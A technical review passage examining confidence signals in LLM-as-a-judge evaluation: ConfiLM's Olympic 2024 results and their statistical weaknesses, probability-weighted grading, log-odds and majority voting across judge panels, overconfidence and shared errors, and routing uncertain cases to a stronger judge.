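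For comparison, Xie and colleagues fine-tuned another model on the same 694 pairs with the confidence phrases removed. Comparing it with ConfiLM should isolate the effect of confidence, but the learning rates also differed, at 5e-5 for ConfiLM and 3e-5 for the comparison model.

### The Olympic 2024 test

The test set contains 50 new instructions about the Paris Olympics, ten for each of five kinds of task. One maths task is to add up a diving team's scores, and one extraction task is to find facts in a supplied article. The same four models wrote the answers. After the same cleaning, 220 of 300 pairs remained, and the annotators agreed on 97.27% of them.

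All the judges were released before the Games, so the results could not have been in their training data. But many of the instructions supply the facts a judge needs, and the tasks are familiar, so the material is out-of-distribution mainly in its topic. ConfiLM's training data also included writing by all four models.

| F1 on Olympic 2024 | Overall | Writing | Roleplay | Maths | Reasoning | Extraction |
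|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B-Instruct, not fine-tuned | 0.536 | 0.267 | 0.650 | 0.693 | 0.635 | 0.388 |
| Twin, fine-tuned without confidence | 0.582 | 0.603 | 0.573 | 0.333 | 0.628 | 0.458 |
| ConfiLM | 0.621 | 0.723 | 0.566 | 0.510 | 0.670 | 0.594 |
| GPT-4o, no confidence in prompt | 0.678 | 0.391 | 0.761 | 0.857 | 0.720 | 0.641 |

ConfiLM had the best writing score of the twelve judges tested, but GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Qwen2-72B all beat it overall. If accurate verdicts on this material were the only goal, GPT-4o without confidence information would have been a better choice.

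Fine-tuning alone accounts for about three quarters of ConfiLM's gain in writing. It raised the score from 0.267 to 0.603, and adding confidence raised it to 0.723. The untuned model and GPT-4o both score well below the 0.5 or so that random guessing would get with two balanced labels. One possible reason is that the general pairwise prompt allows ties while the labels do not, so every tie would count as a mistake. Another is that general judges prefer longer and livelier reports than these annotators did. In either case, fine-tuning could raise the score by teaching the judge the label format or the annotators' taste, without making it better at finding errors.

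In maths, fine-tuning lowered the score from 0.693 to 0.333. Adding confidence recovered only about half of the loss, so ConfiLM is a worse judge of maths answers than the model it was made from.

The gap between ConfiLM and its twin would be 9.4 points instead of 3.9 if all five categories counted equally. This is probably because the categories with large gains, such as maths and extraction, contributed fewer pairs to the final 220. If so, their scores are especially imprecise.

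### Could the 3.9 points be chance?

If F1 is treated as accuracy, the standard error of a score of 0.621 on 220 independent cases is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.621\times 0.379}{220}}\approx 0.033.$$

The 95% interval for ConfiLM runs from about 0.557 to 0.685, which includes both the twin's score and GPT-4o's. Since ConfiLM and the twin judged the same pairs, a paired comparison is more precise. The 3.9-point gap between them is eight or nine pairs. Under McNemar's test, which uses only the pairs where exactly one judge is right, that gap would be significant at the 5% level if there were at most about 19 such pairs, for example 14 where only ConfiLM is right and 5 where only the twin is. Two judges that are each wrong about 40% of the time probably disagree on more pairs than that.

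The pairs are not independent either. They come from only 50 instructions, averaging 4.4 pairs each, and each response can appear in up to three pairs. If a judge's successes on pairs from the same instruction had a correlation of 0.3, the standard error would rise from 3.3 to about 4.7 points. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues that error bars based on the central limit theorem are inadequate for small, specialised tests like this one, so even these figures are rough.

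A more basic problem is that Xie and colleagues used the test set, Olympic 2024, to choose the training settings. They trained ConfiLM and the twin with several combinations of learning rate and number of epochs (passes through the training data) and kept the combination with the best F1 on that set. The best of several noisy scores tends to be too high. Both models had this advantage, so it doesn't necessarily favour ConfiLM, but it makes the gap between them less certain, and neither score estimates performance on new data. Choosing the settings on held-out Alpaca pairs would have avoided this.

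A second training run is somewhat reassuring. Xie and colleagues held out 94 of the 694 pairs as an in-distribution test and retrained both models on the other 600.

| F1 after training on 600 pairs | Alpaca, 94 pairs | Olympic 2024, 220 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B-Instruct, not fine-tuned | 0.518 | 0.519 |
| Twin without confidence | 0.585 | 0.535 |
| ConfiLM | 0.581 | 0.577 |

ConfiLM again beat its twin on the Olympic pairs, this time by 4.2 points, which makes it less likely that the original gap came from one lucky training run. The second result doesn't address the sampling error, because it comes from the same 220 pairs. If those pairs happened to favour ConfiLM the first time, they would do so again.

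When retrained without the 94 pairs, ConfiLM lost 4.4 points on the Olympic test and the twin lost 4.7. The twin trained on 694 pairs (0.582) did slightly better than ConfiLM trained on 600 (0.577). On these figures, adding the confidence phrases helped no more than adding 94 labelled comparisons, which a team could collect without the writers' token probabilities.

Showing the judge confidence made no difference on the Alpaca pairs. Xie and colleagues take this to mean that it helps mainly on unfamiliar material, but the standard error on 94 pairs is about 5 points. The gain of 4.2 points on one test and the loss of 0.4 on the other could therefore reflect the same small effect on both, or no effect.

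Scores for the same judge also sometimes differ. Llama3-8B-Instruct, with no fine-tuning and no confidence, has an Olympic score of 0.536 in the main results and 0.519 in the retraining experiment. PandaLM-7B scores 0.560 in one table and 0.476 in another. Prompts or scoring may have differed, but variation this large makes a gap of 3.9 points hard to interpret.

### Numbers instead of words

Xie and colleagues also trained a version of ConfiLM that received the confidence as a number. Its F1 was 0.505, 11.6 points below the version that received phrases and 7.7 points below an otherwise identical version that received no confidence information. They interpret this as support for expressing confidence in words.

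The size of the drop is puzzling, because the number carries all the information in the phrase. A model that couldn't use the numbers could have learned to ignore them and scored as well as the twin. Perhaps 694 examples were too few for a small model to learn that. Or perhaps small changes to the training data or settings can move the score by several points, which would also cast doubt on the main result. The search for good training settings covered ConfiLM and the twin, so the settings may have suited the version with numbers poorly. Training each version several times with different random seeds would show how much of the difference comes from the format.

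### Low confidence as a sign of invented facts

Xie and colleagues propose that a model assigns lower probabilities to its words when it is making something up, so a judge that sees low response confidence should look for errors. Their example is a news report about a rugby sevens quarterfinal between Australia and Ireland, which the instruction dates to 29 July 2024. Response 1 gives that date and has a confidence of 0.865, while Response 2 gives 30 July and has a confidence of 0.715. GPT-4o preferred Response 2 as more thorough and engaging, and the twin also preferred it. ConfiLM chose Response 1 because Response 2 contained incorrect dates.

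The full example is less convincing. Response 1 also contains invented facts. It says the match took place on a Saturday afternoon, although 29 July 2024 was a Monday, and it quotes an Australian captain who does not appear in the instruction. Response 2 has obvious faults. It leaves in placeholders such as "[Player Name]" and breaks off mid-sentence. A judge could prefer Response 1 because of those faults, or could find the wrong date by comparing it with the instruction.

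Averaging over all tokens is also a poor way to detect a single false detail. Response 2 is roughly 400 tokens long and gives the wrong date three times. If the model had assigned those three date tokens a probability of 0.1 instead of 0.9, the average would have fallen by only 0.006. The actual difference between the responses was 0.150, so most of it must have another cause, such as the many ways to word an embellished match report. Response confidence probably measures how predictable a text is overall, which may correlate with accuracy but also depends on style and length.

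A researcher could test whether the phrases caused ConfiLM's verdict by swapping them between the two responses and running the judge again. If ConfiLM still chose Response 1, it would have found the error some other way. Repeating the test on all 220 pairs would show how often the verdict depends on the phrases and whether relying on them makes ConfiLM more accurate.

Other evidence suggests that a writer's token probabilities contain a little information about quality. In *Early-Token Confidence Predicts Reasoning Quality in Multi-Agent LLM Debate*, Keramati, Cheok and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini write arguments for and against student essays. GPT-5-mini then graded the arguments on how well they followed instructions, justified their claims and used evidence from the essay. The researchers compared many summaries of the token probabilities and reported the ones that best matched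 the grades.

For arguments praising an essay, the best rank correlation between confidence and overall quality was 0.379 on one set of essays and 0.320 on the other. For arguments criticising an essay, it was 0.208 and 0.196. Even at the highest correlation, confidence accounts for only about 14% of the variation in quality ranks. These correlations are probably higher than they would be on new essays, because each is the best result from many summaries of confidence. The quality scores also came from another language model instead of people.

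Severe failures, which included invented evidence, were easier to detect. The best AUROC was 0.849 and 0.759 for supportive arguments and about 0.63 for critical ones. This supports the idea that token probabilities can signal fabrication. But the best predictors of failure came from the first three to five tokens, whereas ConfiLM uses the average over the whole response. That average ranked among the top three predictors only for supportive arguments on one of the two essay sets.

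### Confidence as a clue to the author

The confidence phrases may also have revealed which model wrote each response. This is an inference that Xie and colleagues did not test, but the same four models wrote the training and test responses, and their average confidence differed. InternLM2.5 had the lowest average on both other benchmarks, at 0.782 on MT-Bench and 0.810 on the PandaLM test set, while the other three models ranged from 0.836 to 0.867. A phrase expressing low confidence would therefore suggest that InternLM2.5 wrote the response. If the annotators liked that model's answers less often, ConfiLM could have learned to mark them down without learning anything about uncertainty.

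A simple control would replace each response's confidence with the average for the model that wrote it. If ConfiLM did just as well, the phrases would only be identifying the model. A stricter test would leave one of the four models out of training and use its responses only for testing, so ConfiLM could not have learned that model's usual level of confidence. The result on the Alpaca pairs is some evidence against this explanation, because identifying the model should have helped there too. But with only 94 pairs, the test could easily have missed a small benefit.

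The human labels raise a similar problem. The annotation guidelines listed the "correctness, logical coherence, vividness and confidence of each response" as criteria. "Confidence" may only have meant a confident tone. But if annotators saw the measured confidence, they may have taken it into account, and the labels would then partly reflect the same signal that ConfiLM received. That would put the twin at a disadvantage even if response confidence were unrelated to quality.

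### Adding confidence to a general judge's prompt

Xie and colleagues tested adding the confidence phrases to the prompt without fine-tuning the judge, an approach most teams would prefer. Seven general models judged the Olympic pairs with and without the phrases.

| Judge | Overall F1 without | Overall F1 with | Maths F1 without | Maths F1 with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.678 | 0.653 | 0.857 | 0.809 |
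| GPT-4o-mini | 0.677 | 0.687 | 0.820 | 0.761 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.637 | 0.595 | 0.727 | 0.606 |
| Qwen2-72B | 0.631 | 0.597 | 0.867 | 0.620 |
| Llama3-70B | 0.542 | 0.511 | 0.647 | 0.608 |
| Llama3-8B | 0.536 | 0.545 | 0.693 | 0.677 |
| Llama2-70B | 0.534 | 0.562 | 0.546 | 0.482 |

Overall F1 fell for four of the seven judges, and the average change was a loss of 1.2 points. Xie and colleagues describe the gains as unstable and blame differences in the models' analytical abilities. The changes look erratic in most categories, but maths scores fell for every judge, by 8.5 points on average. The seven results aren't independent, since all the judges saw the same pairs, but a drop in all of them is less likely to be noise than any single change.

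ConfiLM's maths score, by contrast, was 17.7 points higher than its twin's. If both results are real, response confidence contains useful information about maths answers, but a judge needs training to use it. In one test pair about weightlifting, the correct answer has the phrase "Absolute confidence". The wrong answer adds up every lift instead of only the best ones and names the wrong winner, but it still has the phrase "Clearly confident". A judge that trusts this phrase has less reason to doubt the calculation.

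The wording may also influence a judge for reasons unrelated to accuracy. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) compares how LLM judges and people react to answers that express certainty or doubt. These expressions biased the LLM judges but had almost no effect on people, whose accuracy was 87.3% for plain answers, 87.3% with added certainty and 87.0% with added doubt. The comparison with ConfiLM is indirect, because the study's expressions were part of the answer, while ConfiLM's phrases are separate labels. It suggests that a judge given such labels may change its verdict even when they are uninformative, and may then agree less with human judgment.

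### The earlier idea: a second opinion with a confidence score

Xie and colleagues based their approach on SuperContext, a method that some of the same researchers had introduced in *Supervised Knowledge Makes Large Language Models Better In-context Learners* (2023). In that paper, Yang, Zhang and colleagues trained a small classifier, ELECTRA-large (334 million parameters), on a specific task such as deciding whether a review is positive. For each new case, they put the classifier's answer and its confidence into a large language model's prompt, and the large model gave the final answer. They tested the method on 15 datasets from domains that the classifier had not seen in training.

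| System | Average score on 15 datasets | MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT alone | 66.67 | 41.54 |
| ELECTRA-large alone | 79.86 | 87.30 |
| ChatGPT with ELECTRA's answer | 78.43 | 77.21 |
| ChatGPT with ELECTRA's answer and confidence | 80.05 | 87.24 |

Showing ChatGPT the classifier's answer raised its average score by almost 12 points, and adding the classifier's confidence raised it another 1.6. Yang and colleagues call the effect of confidence significant, but more than four fifths of that average gain comes from the two MNLI datasets, which test whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another. On those datasets, ChatGPT had been overruling a good classifier, and the confidence scores raised its performance to the classifier's level.

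On all seven other tasks, ChatGPT without the confidence scored exactly the same as the classifier, presumably because it just copied the answers. With the confidence, it changed the classifier's answer in 3.02% of cases, and 57.88% of those changes were corrections. The whole system scored only 0.19 points higher than the classifier alone, so combining the two models added little. Confidence mostly helped ChatGPT decide when to keep the better-trained classifier's answer.

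Llama2-7B gained more. With 16 examples in the prompt, it averaged 79.08, compared with 76.84 for the classifier and 75.68 for the corresponding version without confidence. But Llama2-7B gave a different answer from the classifier in only 0.50% of cases, so it too mostly repeated the classifier's answers.

SuperContext's success is only weak support for ConfiLM because the two methods provide different information. SuperContext gives ChatGPT a classifier's answer to the same question, along with the classifier's confidence, which indicates how far to trust that answer. ConfiLM receives only the confidence of the two models under evaluation, with no second verdict. A closer equivalent of SuperContext for judging would show an LLM judge a reward model's preference and the probability that this preference is right.

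### What later studies add

No published replication of ConfiLM appears to exist as of October 2026. Researchers have used related signals, but their designs don't isolate the effect of showing confidence to a judge.

*MADRAG* (Keramati, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an essay grader in which one model argues for an essay's strengths, another criticises it and a judge gives the score. The judge sees both arguments, the probability of each argument's first token, and similar essays that people have already scored. With GPT-5, the system's agreement with human scores for the quality of ideas on one essay set was 0.75, measured by quadratic weighted kappa, compared with 0.69 between two human raters. This measure penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

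Keramati and colleagues attribute the improvement to the scored essays and the debate, so the result provides little evidence about the effect of the confidence values. They also call their confidence measure, the probability of an argument's first token, coarse. It may depend mostly on whether the model tends to open with "The" or "This".

No study appears to have shown a judge its own earlier confidence, in words or numbers, and compared its verdicts with and without that information. The closest experiment showed judges only their earlier verdicts. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) asked six models to review their first judgment and correct any mistakes, using three versions of the original prompt. Nearly every combination of model and prompt performed worse after the review. F1 fell by only about 0.01 for GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5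 Flash, but Qwen2.5-7B also produced many more badly formatted verdicts on the complex datasets.

A confidence score might have helped those models choose which verdicts to re-examine, but only if it ranked errors better than the review itself did, since it would have come from the same model that made the mistake. *VERA* (2026) instead uses an internal estimate of the judge's reliability to set how much weight each verified verdict gets in further training, as people supply these verdicts over time. It never shows the judge its own confidence as text. The corrections come from people, and the judge's confidence only affects how much it learns from each one.

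## Can confidence improve a verdict when verdicts are averaged or combined?

A team can also use a judge's confidence without putting it in any prompt. It can average one judge's possible grades, weighted by the judge's confidence in each, or combine several judges' votes and give more weight to the more confident judges. Good evidence supports averaging one judge's grades. The evidence for weighting votes by confidence is weaker, largely because judges are overconfident and tend to make the same mistakes.

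### The average grade instead of the most likely one

Suppose a judge that grades answers from 1 to 10 assigns a probability of 0.40 to a grade of 7, 0.35 to 8 and 0.25 to 9. Normally the software records the most likely grade, 7, although 60% of the probability is on higher grades. The probability-weighted score uses the whole distribution:

$$\bar s(x)=\sum_s s\,p(s\mid x)=7(0.40)+8(0.35)+9(0.25)=7.85$$

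A second answer with a probability of 0.70 on 7 and 0.30 on 6 would also get a 7 under the normal scoring method. Its weighted score is 6.7, so the first answer wins what would otherwise be a tie.

*G-Eval* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) introduced this score because GPT judges gave mostly whole numbers, often the same one, which produced many ties. The paper's evidence was mixed. On SummEval, a set of news summaries with human ratings, weighting raised Spearman's rank correlation with those ratings from 0.346 to 0.401 for GPT-3.5, but only from 0.502 to 0.514 for GPT-4. Kendall's rank correlation fell from 0.446 to 0.418 for GPT-4, which Liu and colleagues attribute to how Kendall's measure handles ties. GPT-4's token probabilities were not available at the time, so they estimated them from 20 samples.

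*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) tested the idea more thoroughly. GPT-4o and three small open judges judged which response was better in 2,985 RewardBench pairs and in 1,132 MT-Bench pairs on which human raters were unanimous. The judges graded each response separately from 1 to 9, graded both in one prompt, or named the better one. They did each task with and without first writing a brief explanation, and a tie earned half a point.

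The mean was more accurate than the most likely verdict in 92 of 120 comparisons. These comparisons reuse the same judges and pairs, so the count is weaker evidence than it looks. But the gains are large when judges grade responses separately. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench.

| Judge | Explanation first, most likely grade | Explanation first, mean | No explanation, most likely grade | No explanation, mean |
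|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1% | 87.4% | 84.0% | 88.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6% | 72.7% | 72.2% | 79.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 60.4% | 63.8% | 62.7% | 72.1% |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 64.3% | 64.6% | 66.0% | 75.2% |

Nearly all of the gain comes from breaking ties. Without an explanation, GPT-4o's most likely grades tied on 17% of pairs and Llama's on 35%. On those pairs, the response with the higher mean grade was the right one 72% of the time for GPT-4o and 69% for Llama. Breaking ties accounts for about 3.7 points of GPT-4o's 4.0-point gain and 6.7 points of Llama's 7.1-point gain.

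The mean is therefore most useful for comparing responses. It can mislead as a grade for a single response. For example, if a judge puts half the probability on 2 and half on 10, the mean is 6, a grade the judge gave no probability.

Asking for finer grades doesn't solve the problem by itself. On a scale from 1 to 99, GPT-4o's most likely grades still tied on 20% of pairs, and their accuracy fell to 81.7%. The mean grade on that scale was 86.7% accurate, and rounding it to a whole number only lowered this to 86.5%.

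Averaging also helps with position bias, a judge's tendency to favour a response because of where it appears. Researchers usually run each comparison in both orders. Suppose a judge gives response A a probability of 0.9 in one order and 0.4 in the other. Counting verdicts produces a tie, but averaging the probabilities gives A 0.65, so A wins. In a test where Llama-3.1-8B could also call two responses equal, averaging the probabilities before choosing a winner raised its accuracy on RewardBench from 56.7% to 73.1%.

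### What happens when the judge reasons first

The mean can beat the most likely grade only if the judge's distribution over grades has some spread. Written reasoning removes much of that spread because the verdict token follows from the reasoning. When GPT-4o wrote an explanation before grading, the standard deviation of its grades on RewardBench fell from 10.3% of the scale to 3.9%. Across the four judges in the table, the mean beat the most likely grade by 7.4 points without an explanation and only 2.3 points with one.

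Small judges that had to name the better response directly were an exception, because they did worse without reasoning first. With verdicts taken from the mean, removing the reasoning lowered Llama-3.1-8B from 74.2% to 68.6% on RewardBench and Prometheus-2-7B from 75.4% to 33.4% on MT-Bench. Wang and colleagues recommend that small judges grade responses separately and large ones compare them directly, in both cases without reasoning first.

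This advice may not apply to newer judges. The models all date from 2024, they wrote only brief explanations, and Wang and colleagues tried only one reasoning prompt per format. *A Closer Look into Using Large Language Models for Automatic Evaluation* (Chiang and Lee, 2023) found that asking ChatGPT to explain its ratings consistently improved their correlation with human ratings. G-Eval doesn't settle whether reasoning helps, because its "chain of thought" is a list of grading steps for each criterion, written before the judge sees any text to grade.

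A team could keep the reasoning and recover some of the spread by sampling several explanations and averaging the resulting grades, though Wang and colleagues did not test this.

The method is still used. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) applies it to GPT-4o's 0-to-100 grades for how coherent a model's responses are and how well they fit human values.

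### The log-odds rule for combining votes

When several judges vote, the log-odds weight follows from how each vote changes the odds. Suppose two responses, A and B, are equally likely to be better, and judge *i* votes for one of them with confidence $p_i$. If that confidence is calibrated, the vote multiplies the odds in favour of the judge's choice by $p_i/(1-p_i)$. If the judges' reports are also independent once the right answer is fixed, these factors multiply:

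$$\frac{P(A\mid\text{votes})}{P(B\mid\text{votes})}=\prod_{i\text{ votes }A}\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\;\prod_{i\text{ votes }B}\frac{1-p_i}{p_i}$$

Taking logarithms turns the product into a weighted vote:

$$\log\frac{P(A\mid\text{votes})}{P(B\mid\text{votes})}=\sum_{i\text{ votes }A}w_i-\sum_{i\text{ votes }B}w_i,\qquad w_i=\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

A wins if the total of the weighted votes is positive. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) states that this rule is the best possible when each judge's accuracy is known and the votes are independent. A judge that is right 30% of the time is then as useful as one that is right 70% of the time, because its negative weight reverses its votes.

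*A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) gives the weight for more than two possible answers as $\log\bigl(mp/(1-p)\bigr)$, where *m* is the number of wrong answers and *p* is the probability that the judge is right. On a five-point scale, a judge that is right 40% of the time has a positive weight, 0.98, because guessing would be right only 20% of the time. If the judge supplies probabilities for all the answers, it can divide its weight among them in proportion to those probabilities.

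The weighted vote's gain over a majority vote depends on how unequal the judges' accuracies are. With three independent judges that are right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time, a majority vote is right 79.2% of the time, while the weighted vote follows the best judge and is right 90% of the time. With accuracies of 95%, 80% and 80%, the majority vote is right 94.4% of the time and the weighted vote 95%.

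### How overconfidence and shared errors break the rule

Both assumptions matter, as two invented panels show.

| Panel | Log-odds vote | Majority vote | Best possible rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two judges right 80% of the time that report 80%, and one right 65% that reports 95% | 65% | 84.8% | 84.8% |
| Two judges right 80% of the time that always agree, and an independent one right 90%, all calibrated | 80% | 80% | 90% |

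In the top row, the overconfident judge has a weight of 2.94 and the two better judges have a combined weight of 2.77, so the overconfident judge decides every case alone. When the better judges agree with each other and disagree with it, they are outvoted even though they are right about 90% of the time. In the bottom row, the rule counts the same evidence twice. The identical judges' shared verdict is worth only 1.39, but they get a combined weight of 2.77 and outvote a better judge with a weight of 2.20.

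Real judges share many errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven developers, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1,000 items from each of three language-inference datasets. A typical item asks whether one sentence follows from another, and 100 people had labelled each one. Kohli then estimated how many independent votes a panel of *k* judges is worth from the average correlation between their errors, φ̄:

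$$n_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\varphi}$$

On the main dataset, MNLI, the correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth only 2.18 independent votes. Even an unlimited number of equally correlated judges would be worth only about 2.6. The nine judges were unanimous on 319 items and wrong on 9.1% of them, whereas independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Some of these errors are probably defensible readings, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. But the panel was also worth only 1.99 votes on RewardBench, where the answers are less ambiguous.

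Weighting each judge by its accuracy added 0.2 points to the majority vote on MNLI and nothing on the other three datasets. Kohli concludes that no weighting scheme can overcome the correlation, but the data don't support so strong a claim. On SNLI, the panel was right on 77.7% of items and the best single judge on 84.2%. Giving that judge all the weight is also a weighting scheme, and it closes almost half of the 14-point gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy predicted for independent judges.

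Weights proportional to accuracy are probably too even to do this, since a judge that is right 84% of the time counts only 12% more than one that is right 75% of the time. A fair test would choose the best judge using separate items, but Kohli did not. Kohli also gave each judge one fixed weight, so the experiment doesn't show whether confidence in individual verdicts would help.

Log-odds weights, which are less even, did better in Li's experiments. With 38 judges on JudgeBench, they raised accuracy from 70.4% for a majority vote to 73.9%. With 104 judges on RewardBench, they raised it from 90.2% to 93.6%. Li used half the labelled pairs to estimate each judge's accuracy and the rest for testing. Keeping only the three most accurate judges worked even better, with 80.3% accuracy on JudgeBench and 95.7% on RewardBench.

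The weighted panel's probabilities got worse even as its verdicts improved. On JudgeBench, log loss, the average of −log of the probability given to the right answer, rose from 0.568 to 1.231, which is worse than the 0.693 a panel would score by always reporting 50%. Double counting would have this effect, because each redundant vote makes the total more extreme.

Li argues that recalibrating the panel on labelled cases fixes this so well that keeping all the judges beats keeping only the best ones. But the reported log loss after recalibration, 0.016 on JudgeBench, is hard to believe. Each wrong verdict has a log loss of at least 0.693, so a panel averaging 0.016 could be wrong on at most 2.3% of pairs. The panel was wrong on 26% before recalibration, and a recalibration curve rarely changes which response the panel prefers.

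### Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge

Tian and colleagues tested 14 models on the 350 pairs in JudgeBench and measured confidence by up to three methods, which were a stated number, agreement over ten samples and token probabilities. GPT-4o was right on about half the pairs, no better than guessing. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.393 for stated confidence, 0.471 for sample agreement and 0.451 for token probabilities. The two best judges, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1, were right on about 77% of pairs and had an ECE of about 0.12 for stated confidence.

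The worst results came from Mistral-Nemo, which was right on 20.3% of pairs, and GPT-4.1-nano, which was right on 26.9%. Guessing between two options would be right about 50% of the time, and the paper doesn't explain why these judges did so much worse. Tian and colleagues may have scored verdicts by a stricter rule, or failed to read some of them correctly. Either would make the judges look more overconfident than they are.

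They also propose a metric, the TH-Score, that considers only verdicts with very high or very low confidence, by default above 90% or below 10%:

$$\text{TH-Score}=\bigl(e^{\,a-0.5}-1\bigr)\times c$$

Here *a* is the accuracy of those verdicts and *c* is the percentage of all verdicts they make up. The score reflects how much work a team could safely automate, but it is a poor measure of overconfidence. A judge that reports 95% on every case and is right 60% of the time scores 10.5, the same as a judge that reports 95% on 18.5% of cases and is right on 95% of those. Most of the published scores are also about half of what the formula gives, so they are best ignored.

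Tian and colleagues combine the judges' verdicts using another language model, the "fuser". It receives the question, both responses, and each judge's choice, confidence and explanation, then gives its own choice and confidence. They compared twelve models as the fuser against several kinds of voting.

| Method on JudgeBench | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 80.00% | 0.108 |
| Vote weighted by stated confidence | 80.00% | 0.104 |
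| Vote weighted by confidence and inverse entropy | 81.71% | 0.085 |
| Fuser: Qwen3-235B | 86.29% | 0.064 |
| Fuser: o3-mini | 84.86% | 0.082 |
| Fuser: GPT-4.1-mini | 83.14% | 0.102 |
| Fuser: Claude Sonnet 4 | 81.71% | 0.091 |
| Fuser: GPT-4.1 | 80.00% | 0.149 |
| Fuser: DeepSeek-R1 | 68.57% | 0.214 |
| Fuser: GPT-4o | 49.71% | 0.441 |
| DeepSeek-R1 alone, majority of ten samples | 85.43% | 0.072 |

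Weighting votes by confidence did not change accuracy. This is unsurprising if most judges report confidence between 80% and 100%, because their weights are nearly equal. Log-odds weights would have differed more, but would also have given the most overconfident judges the most influence. Tian and colleagues did not try recalibrating each judge's confidence before weighting it.

The best fuser, Qwen3-235B, improved on the majority vote. It overruled the majority correctly on 34 pairs and wrongly on 12, a difference that is unlikely to be chance even after allowing for the choice of the best of twelve models. But only four of the twelve fusers beat the majority vote, and seven did worse. GPT-4o overruled the majority correctly on 6 pairs and wrongly on 112. A team would therefore need labelled cases to choose a fuser.

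Tian and colleagues emphasise how much weak models improve as fusers. Mistral-Nemo, for example, was 47 points more accurate as a fuser than as a judge. This comparison is misleading because the fuser sees the verdicts of much stronger judges, and Mistral-Nemo would have gained 60 points by copying the majority verdict.

It is also doubtful that confidence caused the improvement. The fuser is instructed to note the confidence scores but focus on the quality of the explanations, and it also examines both responses itself. Tian and colleagues report no test that removes either the confidence scores or the explanations. Sampling DeepSeek-R1 ten times, which needs neither a panel nor stated confidence, was only three pairs behind the best fuser.

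### When equal weights do as well

Evidence from 2026 adds only a little support for weighting verdicts by confidence. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) drew 16 answers per question from GPT-4.1-nano on eight classification tasks. Weighting the answers by stated confidence beat a majority vote, and a score from 0 to 10 worked better than three verbal levels. But the majority vote used a prompt that didn't ask for confidence, so the difference in prompts may explain some of the gain. The paper calls the result illustrative, and the tasks were classification rather than judging.

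An unweighted majority vote is hard to improve on when the judges are about equally accurate, as the log-odds rule implies. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) found in simulations that learned weights did better than equal ones when independent judges differed in quality. Equal weights also make sense when a team has no labels. *Who can we trust?* (2026) weights judges by how consistent their preferences are, but acknowledges that a consistent majority with a shared bias, such as a preference for long responses, can still decide the ranking.

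An equal vote also provides a confidence estimate of its own. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) shows that if independent judges all have accuracy *p*, a majority that wins by *d* votes is right with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{d}}.$$

If each vote is independently right with probability *p* = 0.7, an 8–6 majority is right 84.5% of the time, as often as a 2–0 majority. These estimates are too high when voters share errors, as the unanimous but wrong verdicts in Kohli show.

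Asking one judge repeatedly has the same weakness. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy on an instruction-following benchmark was 46.3% with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. According to *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), more votes may not help because they push accuracy towards 100% on cases the judge usually gets right and towards zero on those it usually gets wrong. In the paper's coding test, GPT-OSS-120B was usually wrong on 19.8% of the decisions.

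Estimating unequal weights also uses up labelled cases, a drawback that *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (2026) stresses for larger and more complex panels. With 100 labels, the log-odds weight of a judge that is right 80% of the time is 1.39, with a standard error of 0.25. A judge that is right 75% of the time has a weight of 1.10, so 100 labels can't reliably tell the two judges apart. The labels are more useful for checking whether one judge is so much better than the others that the panel is unnecessary.

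## Does sending uncertain cases to a stronger judge beat sending random ones?

A panel calls every judge on every case. Routing costs less, because a cheap judge decides every case first and a stronger judge takes over only some of them. The obvious cases to route are those the cheap judge decided with low confidence. Because a stronger judge should raise accuracy even on cases picked at random, a fair test compares routing by confidence with random routing at the same cost.

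### What routing can gain

If a system routes a share ρ of its cases, its accuracy changes by

$$G=\rho\,(a_2-a_1),$$

where $a_1$ is the first judge's accuracy on the routed cases and $a_2$ is the stronger judge's accuracy on the same cases. With random routing, the expected gain is ρ times the gap between the two judges' overall accuracies.

Suppose the first judge is right on 80% of 1,000 cases and the stronger judge on 85%. Sending 300 random cases to the stronger judge raises overall accuracy by 1.5 percentage points on average. Suppose also that the 300 least confident cases contain 150 of the first judge's 200 errors, so it is right on only half of them. If the stronger judge is right on 75% of those cases, sending them instead gains 0.3 × 25 = 7.5 points. If those cases are also hard for the stronger judge and it is right on only 55%, the gain is 1.5 points, the same as from random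 routing, even though the cases sent include three quarters of the first judge's errors.

A routed system can also beat the stronger judge. Its lead equals the share of cases the first judge keeps, multiplied by how much more accurate the first judge is than the stronger one on those cases. In the example with a 7.5-point gain, the first judge is right on 92.9% of the cases it keeps, while the stronger judge would be right on 89.3% of them. The system is therefore right on 87.5% of all cases, 2.5 points more than the stronger judge alone.

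### Measuring distance from the training data

In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) directly compared sending uncertain cases to a stronger judge with sending random ones. Their first judge was a reward model built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and trained on 6,766 human preferences from HelpSteer2-Preference, with each pair of responses shown in both orders. The stronger judge was the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

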